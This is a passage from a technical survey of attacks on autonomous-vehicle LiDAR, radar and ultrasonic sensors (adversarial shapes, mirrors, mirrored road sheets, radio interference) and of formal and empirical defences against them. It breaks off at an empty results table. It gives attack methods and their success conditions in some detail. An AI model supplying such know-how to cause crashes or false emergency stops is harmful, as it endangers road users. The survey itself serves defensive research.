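The rooftop shape of Tu and colleagues, designed to pass for cargo, is one example. A single shape worked for many cars in many scenes, but its success depended heavily on the detector. It hid 77 per cent of cars from PIXOR, a detector that converts the point cloud to a grid of occupied and empty cells, and 81 per cent from a variant that also records how densely points fill each cell. Shapes optimised against PointPillars hid 58 per cent. The rate was only 32 per cent against PointRCNN, which works on individual points, and for cars near the sensor it was close to zero. Tu and colleagues suspect that the shape cannot suppress every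 detection of a nearby car because the car returns so many points, each of which can produce a detection.

They repeated the exercise with everyday objects whose surfaces they altered by no more than 3 centimetres. An altered couch hid 69 per cent of cars and an altered canoe 60 per cent. The unaltered couch hid 23 per cent and the unaltered canoe 27 per cent, so a driver carrying an ordinary couch or canoe could cause the same failure by accident.

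All of this was done in simulation, by adding the objects to recorded KITTI scans, and nobody tested a physical object. Tu and colleagues also used a measure of success that favours the attacker. They counted a car as hidden if no detected box overlapped the true one by more than 70 per cent, so an off-centre detection could count as a miss. A box half a metre out of place is still much more useful than no box to a car that has to brake.

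Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used ordinary flat mirrors in *Seeing is Deceiving*. A mirror can hide an object by deflecting the laser light so that no echo returns. It can also create a phantom object. If a beam hits a mirror 10 metres away, bounces to a wall 5 metres from the mirror, and returns by the same path, the sensor records a point 15 metres away, as if the light had travelled in a straight line. That point is behind the mirror, where there may be only open road. A check that the light came from the sensor would accept this point, because the mirror only redirects the sensor's own light.

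In the removal test, a traffic cone half a metre tall stood 4 metres in front of a stationary car, with a mirror between them. The cone disappeared from the point cloud at every mirror angle tested. In the other test, a driver approached a group of mirrors at 8 kilometres an hour. Phantom points appeared in every trial, and with the largest mirror area they formed a cluster about the size and shape of a vehicle. How long the phantom lasted depended on the angle of the mirrors, because the reflection reaches the sensor only from certain positions. Yahia and colleagues also report that such a phantom made a test vehicle running Autoware perform a false emergency stop.

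*Shadow Hack*, an attack presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, creates a phantom car by removing LiDAR points. It exploits the labels in the KITTI dataset, which mark cars visible in the accompanying photographs even when the LiDAR recorded little or nothing of them. Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, in *Invisible but Detected*, counted 28,242 labelled cars, of which 332 contained no points and about a tenth contained ten or fewer. A network trained on these labels can learn to treat a car-sized gap in the ground points as a sign of a car. The attacker makes such a gap by laying a flat, mirrored sheet on the road to reflect the laser light away from the sensor.

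With a real sheet and a stationary LiDAR, the detector PointPillars reported a non-existent car in 100 per cent of scans at 10 metres and 98 per cent at 15, but in none at 5, 20 or 25 metres. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would pass through the range where the attack works in between 0.4 and 1.1 seconds. That may be long enough to trigger hard braking, though nobody tested a moving car. A second detector, SECOND-IoU, made the same error at 10 metres but almost never at other distances.

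The attack also depends on the detector and its training data. It had no effect on PointRCNN, and it failed against PointPillars when that network was trained on two other public datasets, nuScenes and Lyft, whose labels cover only objects with LiDAR points. When Kobayashi and colleagues relabelled KITTI the same way, the attack became much less effective there too. They point out that developers have a good reason to label hidden cars, since a system should keep track of a car that briefly disappears behind a lorry. Water droplets on the sheet also spoil the effect, wind can blow the sheet away, and passing cars can bend it.

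Jin and colleagues attacked LiDARs with radio waves instead of light. The wiring inside a LiDAR can act as an antenna, so a strong enough signal creates false voltages in its circuits. They tested five commercial LiDARs and achieved four effects: ranging errors of up to 10 centimetres, the loss or displacement of points, the injection of points in chosen patterns, and a complete shutdown. On the VLP-16 they injected more than 16,000 points, which is over half of the shots the sensor fires in a scan at ten scans a second. It is also more than ten times the number that Sun and colleagues thought would make a phantom car indistinguishable from a real one.

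The shutdown attack exploits a safety feature. A LiDAR monitors its own temperature, voltage and motor, partly because a beam that stopped moving could injure someone's eyes. An attacker who falsifies these readings can make the LiDAR detect a serious fault and switch itself off. It stays off after the attack ends, until someone restarts it by hand. Jin and colleagues shut down two of the five models this way, one with a rotating scanner and one with a tiny moving mirror.

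The attacker must know which LiDAR the car has and study a similar one beforehand, but needs no access to the driving software. The range is short so far. Jin and colleagues report hiding an object from 5 metres away, and some further trials in motion. That range would be enough to attack a car waiting at a red light. Defences that verify the incoming light do little against this attack, because a false signal can enter the circuit after the photodetector.

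### Radar, thermal cameras and ultrasonic sensors

An attacker can deceive radar in much the same way as LiDAR, because both infer distance from a returning signal. Sato and colleagues cite a 2019 demonstration in which Miura and colleagues produced false distances on an FMCW radar, which measures distance in the same way as an FMCW LiDAR. The attacker has an advantage in power because a radar echo from a small object has to travel out and back and fades with the fourth power of distance, while a signal sent straight at the radar fades only with the square. Doubling the distance makes the true echo 16 times weaker but the false one only 4 times weaker. But radar also measures speed, so a convincing phantom needs a distance and a speed that remain consistent over time. Any tracker that compares the two can detect a phantom that stays 30 metres away while its Doppler shift indicates that it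 is approaching at 10 metres a second.

A thermal camera emits no signal, so an attacker has no echo to forge, and the camera has no outgoing signal to mark and recognise. The attacker has to change the heat that reaches the lens. Anything warm and roughly the shape of a person might pass for a pedestrian, and anything that blocks body heat might hide one. Ordinary window glass blocks it because it is almost opaque at the wavelengths these cameras detect, although people can see through it. Heat spreads through materials and takes time to change, which makes it hard to reproduce the fine patterns that fool image networks. A person could inspect the camera's images afterwards, but nobody on the street can judge by eye whether an object is at 20 degrees or 35.

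Ultrasonic sensors require the least precision from an attacker who wants to create a false obstacle, for example behind a parking car. A timing error of almost a millisecond moves the obstacle by only 15 centimetres, while for LiDAR an error nearly a million times shorter has the same effect. An attacker can also weaken a real echo with soft materials that absorb sound. Sato and colleagues cite 2016 work by Yan, Xu and Liu on contactless attacks against both ultrasonic sensors and radar. Ultrasonic sensors are used mainly for parking, so attacking them can do only modest damage, such as making a car refuse to park or bump into a post.

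### How the attacks on LiDAR compare

All of these attacks reach the sensor from outside, through light, sound, heat or radio waves. An attacker who can touch the car has simpler options, such as covering part of the LiDAR's window, which leaves a gap that the software may treat as empty space. Someone with access to the car's internal network could alter the point cloud after it leaves the sensor, and someone who can add false examples to the training data could train the detector to miss a chosen object. The attack set considered here excludes tampering and data poisoning, which call for different protection, such as inspections, secure software and control over where training data comes from.

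| Attack on LiDAR | What changes | Could a person notice? | Knowledge needed | Largest demonstrated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser injection | False points replace true ones in chosen directions | The device, but not the light | The sensor's firing rhythm | Vehicle under Autoware, at up to 15 km/h, stops for a phantom wall |
| Laser removal | Points of a real object scatter or vanish | The device, but not the light | Little; rough scan timing if the sensor uses fingerprinting | Vehicle under Autoware hits a mock car at 5 km/h; pedestrian hidden from a car at 60 km/h |
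| Shaped object | A real object adds points that mislead the detector | Yes, but it looks like cargo | Outputs of the same or a similar detector | About 80% of cars hidden from one type of detector, in recorded scans only |
| Mirror | The sensor's own light takes a detour | Yes | The layout of the site and the rough position of the sensor | Traffic cone vanishes; phantom causes an emergency stop under Autoware |
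| Mirrored sheet on the road | Ground points disappear | Yes, but it can look like a puddle | The sensor's specifications and a similar detector | Phantom car at 10 and 15 m from a stationary sensor |
| Radio interference | False voltages arise in the sensor's circuits | The equipment, but not the signal | The model of LiDAR | More than 16,000 false points; shutdown until a manual restart |

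## What a complete defence would have to guarantee

An attacker can falsify a scan in many ways, using lasers, mirrors or radio waves, and a defence that stops one attack may do nothing against the others. A manufacturer that claims to stop every attack has to specify which attacks it means and what counts as stopping one.

### The definition

Call the scene w. It includes everything physically around the car, with the positions and speeds of all road users. The attacker picks an action a from the attack set A, which also includes doing nothing. The sensors produce a reading S(w, a), and the car's processing f turns that reading into an output. Safe(w) is the set of outputs that are acceptable in scene w, and the operating domain W is the set of scenes that the manufacturer intends the car to handle. A defence is complete if

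f(S(w, a)) ∈ Safe(w) for every w in W and every a in A.

Here, "reading" means all scans up to the present, because the tracker also uses earlier ones. An output counts as safe only if it leaves the car a safe way to continue, so the car has to start braking while it can still stop.

The output can be a list of objects or a manoeuvre. For a list, Safe(w) might contain every list that places each road user within half a metre of their true position. For a manoeuvre, it contains everything the car could do without endangering anyone. The second definition is less strict because it allows harmless errors, such as mistaking a van for a lorry and stopping behind it.

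A guarantee that covers every scene requires a description of those scenes. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) uses the operating domain and the risk of a crash to derive what the car must perceive, at what range, how quickly and with how much uncertainty. For pedestrians alone, its list includes pose, movement, activity, clothing, lighting, how much of the person is hidden and how crowded the street is. A proof needs a mathematical model of what the sensor records in all these cases. This is hard partly because, as *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains, formal specifications use terms such as "pedestrian", while raw sensor data consists of numbers that don't correspond to such terms. "Do not hit the pedestrian" needs no description of the pedestrian's points, because Safe(w) depends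 on the scene and not on the scan. Proving anything about S, however, raises the same difficulty.

A defence that covers every attack must work even when the defender commits to f first and the attacker then chooses a. *Motivating the Rules of the Game* (Gilmer et al.) stresses how much this order matters. If the attacker had to move first, the defender could collect examples of the attack and train a model to recognise them. A complete defence must also stop attacks that nobody knows how to find. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) notes that adversarial examples may exist but be too hard to compute. That difficulty would protect a car in practice, but it would not make the car's defence complete.

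The set of attacks a defence covers can quickly go out of date. *Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems* (2022) proposes a way to control a vehicle safely during an attack. It assumes that a spoofing laser can inject false points only within a horizontal angle of 8 degrees, and that the system's state can be worked out from the sensors that are not attacked. *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated an attack the same year that removed points across 45 degrees.

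### What completeness is easily confused with

High test accuracy does not guarantee that a network has no errors close to typical inputs. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed this with a toy problem in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, better known as *Adversarial Spheres*. They trained a network to tell whether a point in 500-dimensional space lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, it classified 20 million new ones without error. A search that followed the network's gradient along the spheres still found errors, and on the inner sphere the nearest error was on average only 0.18 from a random point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

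Research on defences usually measures robust accuracy, the share of random test inputs that a particular search for attacks fails to turn into errors. Because this is an average, an attacker facing a model with 95 per cent robust accuracy can wait at a junction that resembles the other 5 per cent of inputs. A better search may also find more errors, so the figure is at best an upper limit on the model's robustness.

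A certificate proves that the model's output stays the same for every reading within a stated distance of a given reading. It does not cover other scenes, and the certified output may be wrong if the model misread the original scan. A spoofing laser may also change the scan by much more than the stated distance.

Detecting an attack doesn't guarantee correct perception, since a car can know that someone is attacking it without knowing where the pedestrian is. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) shows that, for linear systems and a monitor that checks one moment at a time, there is an attack on k measurements that the monitor can't identify if and only if there is an attack on at most 2k measurements that it can't detect. Suppose two sensors measure the distance to the same van and an attacker falsifies one of them. The readings disagree, so the car detects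 the attack, but it can't tell which sensor is right. With a third sensor it can, provided the attacker controls only one. Detection is also not always necessary, since a car already driving very slowly past a school may be safe without noticing the attack.

"Complete" also has an established meaning in neural network verification, where it describes a verifier rather than a car. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network gives the same label to all inputs near a given one. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if everything it reports as robust is robust, and complete if it reports every robust case as robust. By that definition, a program that always answers "robust" is complete, though useless. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses a stricter definition,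 under which a complete verifier produces a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. Even so, a complete verifier applied to a poor detector will just produce one counterexample after another. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams took part in the 2025 annual competition for these tools, with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks.

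Szász and colleagues also show that f has to be the program that runs on the car. Verifiers analyse an ideal network that computes with exact numbers, but computers round. In single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 comes to 0, but subtracting before adding gives 1. Szász and colleagues used such differences to build networks that behave well in theory but badly once deployed, and every verifier they tested missed the problem. Although an attacker would need to design the network to do this, which is outside the attack set considered here, a proof about the ideal network still may not hold for the program on the car.

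### Two scenes, one reading

A real van and a phantom that produce identical scans are one case of a general limit. Suppose that two scenes w₁ and w₂ in the operating domain can yield the same reading x. That is, A contains actions a₁ and a₂ for which

S(w₁, a₁) = S(w₂, a₂) = x.

Suppose also that Safe(w₁) and Safe(w₂) have no output in common. Then no f is complete.

The car receives x in both scenes, so it produces the same output f(x) in both. A complete defence would need f(x) to be in both Safe(w₁) and Safe(w₂). No output is in both sets, so f fails in at least one of the scenes.

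Choosing the car's output at random doesn't solve the problem. Its chances of being safe in w₁ and in w₂ add up to at most 1, so it fails at least half the time in at least one of the two scenes.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) calculates the lowest error a two-class classifier can achieve under attack. Two examples are adversarially indistinguishable if the attacker can turn both into the same input. If they belong to opposite classes, any classifier gets at most one of them right. For a finite set of equally likely examples, half from each class, the lowest possible error depends on how many such pairs can be formed without using any example twice. Each pair forces one error, so if 100 examples allow at most 20 pairs, even the best possible classifier gets 20 per cent wrong under attack. The attacker can be allowed any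 set of changes, not only those within some distance of the original input, so the result also applies to laser spoofing.

In control engineering, *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (2011) had already defined an attack as undetectable if some normal state of the network would have produced the same measurements without an attack.

With more than two scenes, checking them in pairs is not enough. For example, three scenes might yield the same reading, where the car may brake or steer left in the first, steer left or right in the second, and brake or steer right in the third. Any two of them share a safe output, but no output is safe in all three. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) handles the corresponding problem for classifiers by recording conflicts among larger groups of examples as well as pairs. For a car, a complete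 f exists if and only if, for every possible reading, all the scenes that could have produced it share at least one safe output. f can then choose that output, but if the scenes share none, the proof above applies to the whole group.

In a removal attack, for example, a pedestrian stands in the lane in scene w₁, and an attacker's laser removes all of the pedestrian's points from the scan. Sato and colleagues came close to doing this even on sensors with fingerprinting. In scene w₂ the lane is empty. The pedestrian in w₁ also blocks the LiDAR's view of the road behind, so removing the pedestrian's points leaves a gap in the scan. But the attacker can leave the same gap in w₂ by aiming the same laser at the same patch of empty road, which makes the two readings identical.

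If the output is a list of objects, it must include the pedestrian in w₁ and must not include one in w₂, so no detector that relies on this LiDAR alone is complete against this attack.

Whether the two scenes share a safe manoeuvre depends on the distance available for stopping. A car that travels at speed v and has to stop within d metres needs a constant deceleration of v²/2d. At 50 kilometres an hour, with the gap 40 metres ahead, that is 2.4 metres per second squared. Braking this gently avoids hitting the pedestrian in w₁ and only delays the car in w₂, so the scenes share a safe output. If the pedestrian instead steps out from behind a parked van 12 metres ahead, with the attack already under way, the car has to brake about as hard as it can. If a lorry is following closely, braking that hard when the road ahead is empty may cause a crash, so it is not in Safe(w₂). The scenes then share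 no safe output, and no software can guarantee safety in both.

An attacker with finer control could fill the gap with false points where the road surface should be. The scan would then match a normal scan of an empty road, and the car could protect the pedestrian only by slowing down on every road that looks empty.

### Three ways out

The proof holds only if different scenes can produce the same sensor reading and no single output is safe for all of them. A defender can prevent the scenes from producing the same reading by shrinking A or adding information to S, or can ensure that some output is safe for all of them.

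A defence can shrink A, the set of attacks it must cover, by making some attacks impossible. For example, a LiDAR that fires at random intervals blocks attacks that depend on predicting the next pulse. A researcher can also shrink A by assuming a weaker attacker, which makes the proof easier but protects the car only if something physical enforces the assumption.

Adding information to S means measuring something that differs between the two scenes. A radar might detect the pedestrian whose LiDAR points are gone, and pulse fingerprinting lets the sensor check whether returning light carries the mark it put on its own pulses. Software can't replace a missing measurement. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) proves that how much task-relevant information a sensor provides limits how well any controller can do on average, and computes these limits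 for tasks that include avoiding obstacles with a noisy depth sensor. The results concern noise, not attackers, who can be expected to do more harm. A new sensor also gives the attacker a new target, so A may grow along with S.

Ensuring a shared safe output means making sure that the same action is acceptable whichever scene is real. Slowing down is the obvious candidate. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a system that infers which states are consistent with its observations, then acts as if the riskiest of them were true. It infers these states using a perception contract, a simplified description of the trained model that is broad enough to include the outputs the real model may give. Earlier work had built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing. A contract built from data covers the conditions the data came from, but an attacker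 need not stay within those conditions.

To be useful, a complete defence must also let the car drive at a reasonable speed when nobody is attacking it. Without this requirement, a car that never moves would be complete against every removal attack, since standing still is safe in nearly every scene. Shafahi and colleagues note a related problem with classifiers that may answer "don't know", which an attacker can make useless by pushing inputs into that category. Similarly, a robotaxi that stops at every suspicious gap hurts nobody on a quiet street, but anyone with a laser can stop it.

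*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) points out that most existing defences work inside the perception software and are built on the implicit assumption that they will usually succeed. The paper examines whether the controller can keep the car safe after those defences have failed. Under the definition above, completeness depends on what the car does, so this is the more relevant test.

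### Whether adversarial examples are inevitable

A complete defence would be impossible if every model had adversarial examples, even if no two scenes produced the same reading. Several theorems appear to prove that every model does have them. They rely on a property of spaces with many dimensions called concentration of measure. Under suitable conditions, any set that fills half of such a space lies very close to almost every point in it. On a sphere in 500 dimensions, for example, a small step from a random point is usually enough to reach a given hemisphere. If the inputs that a model gives some other label form such a set, a small change to almost any input can change its label.

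Gilmer and colleagues proved a version of this for their two spheres. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the points on the inner sphere, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1 per cent, the limit is 0.10. Cutting the error rate to one in a million only raises it to 0.21. The networks they trained came close to the limit, so for this problem the way to gain robustness was to make fewer errors. But the theorem needs some errors to start from. A simpler network, whose structure suited the problem, learned to separate the spheres perfectly from 50 million examples and had no adversarial examples at all. The same network trained on only a million examples made no error in 20 million tests and did have them.

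Shafahi and colleagues removed the need for initial errors. They took inputs whose n values all lie between 0 and 1, like the pixels of an image, and considered any class to which the model assigns at most half of all possible inputs. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, correct a slip in the published formula. With the correction, a random member of the class is either misclassified or within a distance ε of an input with another label, with probability at least

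1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

U is the maximum probability density of the class. If the class is spread evenly over all possible inputs, U is 1, and a distance of 1 is enough for 99.3 per cent of its members. That distance is very small for an image with 150,000 values, where the two most distant inputs are 387 apart.

The result depends on U. Real classes are not spread evenly, because almost all random combinations of pixels look like static. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable is ill-posed. Each problem has some limit on robustness, which depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how changes are measured.

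Their theorem on sparse changes comes closest to a LiDAR attack. It lets the attacker replace up to k of the n values, and gives a probability of at least 1 − 2U · exp(−k²/n). A VLP-16 scan has about 28,900 values, one distance for each shot, scaled to the sensor's range. If scans were spread evenly over all possible combinations, changing about 390 of these values, or 1.4 per cent, would be enough to fool any detector on 99 per cent of scans. Lasers can already falsify more points than that. But real scans are not spread evenly, because roads have flat surfaces and neighbouring shots hit them at similar distances. If each distance varied over only a tenth of the sensor's range for scans of a given kind, U would be at least 10²⁸⁹⁰⁰, and the theorem would not guarantee success even to an attacker who changed every value. The theorem also lets the attacker choose which values to change, while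 a spoofing laser affects only those in its window.

Later work has established when robust models can exist. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove that a model can be robust only if at least one class is concentrated in a tiny part of the input space, whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. A robust model is guaranteed to exist if the classes are also more than 2ε apart, except in a small share of cases. Without that separation, two classes might be concentrated in the same region. As in the indistinguishability proof, if a van and an empty lane were less than 2ε apart, an attacker could make them identical by moving each by less than ε. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, likewise derives limits on robustness from how the classes lie relative to each other, not from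 a model's ordinary errors.

Researchers have tested whether real data meets these conditions. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) found that concentration of measure was not the only reason existing classifiers were vulnerable, and concluded that the impossibility theorems were no reason to give up on building better classifiers. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues studied photographs of seeds and food, as well as AI-generated pictures. The classes occupied such small volumes that the lower limit from Shafahi's theorem fell below zero, which makes it meaningless. They then trained 192 networks on the same pictures at different resolutions and attacked them. For the most robust networks, going from 64 by 64 pixels to 400 by 400 reduced the average squared change per value that an attacker needed for 90 per cent success by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for the AI-generated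 pictures. It is not yet known why the networks became easier to fool at higher resolution even though the theorem did not apply.

Two results from 2026 are more encouraging. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) shows that when the choice of models is rich enough, training against changes of size ε moves the boundary between two classes away from its ideal position by a distance proportional to ε at best and to its square root at worst. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, learning to resist an attacker takes at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning. The proof covers any rule about which changes the attacker may make, so it could in principle include a spoofing laser. However, it guarantees only a low rate of errors on average,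 with high probability, whereas a complete defence must allow no errors.

These theorems neither rule out a complete defence for LiDAR nor supply one. Most assume an attacker who can make a small change anywhere, while a spoofing laser makes large changes in one place. Against a spoofing laser, the number of dimensions matters less than whether two scenes with no safe output in common can produce the same scan. That depends mainly on the sensors and lasers, which engineers can change, so a proof that a complete defence is impossible for one car may not hold for another.

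### Whether completeness is the wrong goal

Many safety engineers would object that no safety-critical system is complete in this sense, and that nobody asks for one that is. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that two sets of rules for automated driving, UN Regulation 157 and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426, treat safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, with human driving as the baseline. ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that arise without any component breaking, applies the same principle. Under this standard, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), developers set criteria for the remaining risk and then have to show that the car meets them, including in scenarios nobody has thought of.

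*Motivating the Rules of the Game* (Gilmer et al.) points out that stop signs blow over in the wind and that some junctions that should have one do not. A car has to cope with a missing sign whether or not an attacker removed it. A detector that resists tiny alterations but recognises ordinary signs less well may do more harm than good. Money spent on proving a defence against rare laser attacks might save more lives if it went into better braking or night vision.

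The objection holds for the decision to let a car on the road. No regulator could demand a proof for every scene, and a car that prevents many ordinary crashes may be worth having even if a determined attacker can cause one. But reasoning about residual risk relies on frequencies. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains that under ISO 26262, the standard for faults in a car's electronics, engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the car is exposed to it and how well people can control it. A pattern of points that occurs by chance once in a billion hours would add little to the estimated risk, but an attacker who knows the pattern can produce it every evening at the same junction and, after the first success, tell others how. Miles driven without an attack provide almost no evidence about how often attacks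 will happen.

A guarantee that covers every attack in a stated set holds no matter how many people attempt those attacks. Estimates of that number, based on the cost of the equipment and the likelihood of getting caught, are unreliable and can change overnight if someone publishes instructions or sells a finished device. With the guarantee, only the risk from attacks outside the set has to be estimated, and the set's definition makes clear exactly which attacks those are.

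## Training and consistency checks without a guarantee

Most published defences for LiDAR are empirical, meaning that they are backed by test results but carry no guarantee. Researchers test the defended system against known attacks and report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the intended false output. Some defences train the detector on attacked data to make it harder to fool. Others leave the detector unchanged and check whether a scan could have come from a real scene.

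### Training on attacked data

Adversarial training puts attacked inputs into the training data together with the correct answers. In its standard form, it looks for the network parameters θ that minimise the average, over all training scans, of

max J(θ, x ⊕ a, y), with a in A.

As before, J measures the error against the correct output y, and x ⊕ a is the attacked scan. For each scan, a search looks for the attack in A that increases J the most, and training adjusts the network to reduce J under that attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version on handwritten digits, and their network's error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent.

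The network trains only on the attacks that the search finds. Sun and colleagues add that the method doesn't strictly apply to LiDAR spoofing, because it assumes a classifier and small changes to the input. For a simpler version, they generated 100 phantom cars of 60 points each, put two into every KITTI training scan, and retrained two detectors. The success rate of other 60-point phantoms fell from 83.6 to 70.1 per cent against PointPillars and from 88.3 to 79.7 per cent against PointRCNN. Both detectors also became more than 10 per cent worse at finding KITTI's hardest real cars, which are mostly hidden or cut off at the edge of the picture.

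Sun and colleagues conclude that the detectors had only become worse at detecting hidden cars, without learning to recognise phantoms. That seems right, because a phantom copied from a partly hidden car consists of the same points as the car, so a network can distinguish the two only by whether something stands in front of them.

They therefore changed the network's input. A hidden car and the lorry hiding it can be metres apart when viewed from above, but they appear next to each other in the front view, from the sensor's position. Their design, sequential view fusion, first uses the front view to estimate how likely each point is to belong to a vehicle, then passes the points and their scores to an ordinary detector. This reduced the average attack success rate from about 80 to 2.3 per cent for phantoms of up to 200 points. Accuracy on real cars that were moderately difficult to detect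 fell by two to three points on a 100-point scale.

### Checking one injected car

Sun and colleagues also built CARLO, a check that runs after the detector and needs no retraining. Suppose an attacker injects 60 points 6 metres ahead and the detector draws a box around them and reports a car. A real car at that distance returns about 2,000 points, so the sensor fires about 2,000 shots towards the box. The attacker has falsified 60 of them. If the rest all return an echo, 1,940 points lie on the road or on other objects behind the supposed car. CARLO calculates

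g = (points behind the box) / (all points in the directions the box covers),

which here is 1,940/2,000, or 97 per cent. A real car blocks most of the light, so g should be low. CARLO concludes that the box is mostly air and removes the car from the list.

For some boxes g is inconclusive, because detectors misplace boxes slightly and points on the road make the count less accurate. CARLO then runs a slower check, which divides the box into cells 25 centimetres across and traces each shot from the sensor to its point. Any cell a shot crossed on the way must be air. In the KITTI training data, the share of air cells in real cars did not overlap with the share in 600 simulated phantoms, even with an allowance for misplaced boxes. Tracing takes about 100 milliseconds per car, but few boxes need it, so the average is 8.5 milliseconds.

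CARLO cut the average attack success rate to about 5.5 per cent. It also removed some of the detectors' ordinary mistakes, such as a flower bed reported as a vehicle, so accuracy rose slightly. At least 99.5 per cent of its rejections were correct, but every test scan contained a phantom. On ordinary roads, where phantoms are rare, real vehicles would make up a larger share of the rejections. The real vehicles it rejected were all at least 40 metres away, which Sun and colleagues considered too far to affect immediate driving. That is reasonable in a city, but a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour needs 48 metres to stop when braking at 8 metres per second squared.

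If the attacker instead removes a pedestrian's points from the scan, the detector draws no box and CARLO has nothing to check. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) makes this objection to CARLO and to two other checks designed for injected objects. It also argues that even if a check were given the right location, counting points there would help less against an attack that disturbs only a few of them. In the paper's simulations, disturbing three one-degree-wide slices of the scan hid 97 per cent of pedestrians.

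CARLO also fails against a dense phantom. Sun and colleagues thought no detector could tell about 1,500 false points from a real car. With that many points, g in the example above drops to 25 per cent.

### Shadows and history

Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020), in *Shadow-Catcher*, check the empty region behind an object, where the LiDAR's light can't reach. They looked for these shadows by hand in 120 KITTI scenes and found them behind 597 of 607 objects. The expected length of a shadow is

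l = d · h/(H − h),

where d is the distance to the far end of the object, h its height and H the height of the sensor. With a sensor 2 metres above the road, a car 1.5 metres high whose far end is 8 metres away should cast a shadow 24 metres long. If the region contains too many points, the object is probably a phantom. Shadow-Catcher identified abnormal shadows with more than 94 per cent accuracy. Unlike CARLO, it also works for pedestrians and cyclists, whose sparse points make them easier to forge.

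False points replace the real ones behind them, so an attacker who can inject enough false points can empty the region and forge a shadow. The attacker needs fewer points at greater distances. With the sensor used for KITTI, a patch of road 2 metres square returns about 860 points at 5 to 10 metres but fewer than 200 at 15 to 20 metres. Hau and colleagues assumed an attacker with 200 points and put the check's effective range at 10 metres. They also accept that no defence would work against an attacker who can match the sensor's point density.

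*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) proposes 3D-TC2, a check for phantoms that appear suddenly and so are missing from earlier scans. It uses a second network to predict from the 20 previous scans what should now occupy each small square of ground. If most squares under a reported car should hold only background, the check flags the car. It caught more than 98 per cent of phantom cars, but each of these existed in only one scan. An attacker could start the phantom farther away and keep it going until it appears in the previous scans too.

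Real objects can appear suddenly too. A child who runs out from behind a parked van may be absent from earlier scans, and a car that ignored every such object would be dangerous. The prediction was also less reliable for pedestrians. In scans without an attack, it matched more than 80 per cent of the squares under real vehicles, but for pedestrians the researchers report only that it matched more than half, the minimum for passing the check.

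### Looking for hidden objects

Shadows can also reveal an object that the detector has missed. If an attack stops the detector from reporting a van but leaves the region behind it empty, that region shows that something is blocking the light. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau, Demetriou and Lupu, 2022) searches the scan for such regions and uses them to locate the obstacle. It reports high accuracy in matching shadows to objects and precise distance estimates.

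When You, Xu and Demetriou rebuilt this check and ran it on 7,481 KITTI scenes with no attack, it raised a false alarm in 4,561 of them, or 60.96 per cent. It often misclassified naturally sparse background as a shadow. The original code was not public, so the rebuilt version may perform worse than the original, although Demetriou co-wrote both papers.

A usable check would have to do thousands of times better. A car that makes ten scans a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a check that wrongly raised an alarm on one scan in 10,000 would give about four false alarms an hour. If someone attacked the car once every 1,000 hours, there would be about 3,600 false alarms for each real attack. Requiring an alarm in several successive scans would help, but a sparse hedge can look suspicious in all of them, and each extra scan delays braking by a tenth of a second.

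### Nine detectors under attack

Most of these tests used detectors from 2018 and 2019. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) tested nine detectors, most of them newer, on more than 460,000 simulated point clouds. They took 195 drives of about 20 seconds each from Waymo's public dataset and made twelve attacked versions of each, with the attack switching on and off every 3.2 seconds.

For injection, they replayed the points of a real recorded vehicle 15 to 20 metres ahead of the car, discarding any that other objects would have hidden. The phantom vehicle either kept a constant distance from the car or stayed at a fixed place on the road, like a parked vehicle. For removal, they deleted points in a sector around a real vehicle, at the rates Sato and colleagues had measured with their laser.

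The table gives results for the hardest fixed-position injection (500 to 1,000 points) and two removal widths. Clean accuracy is mean average precision, a score out of 100 that drops when the detector misses real objects or reports false ones.

| Detector | Scans used | Clean accuracy | Injection success | Removal success, 20° | Removal success, 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
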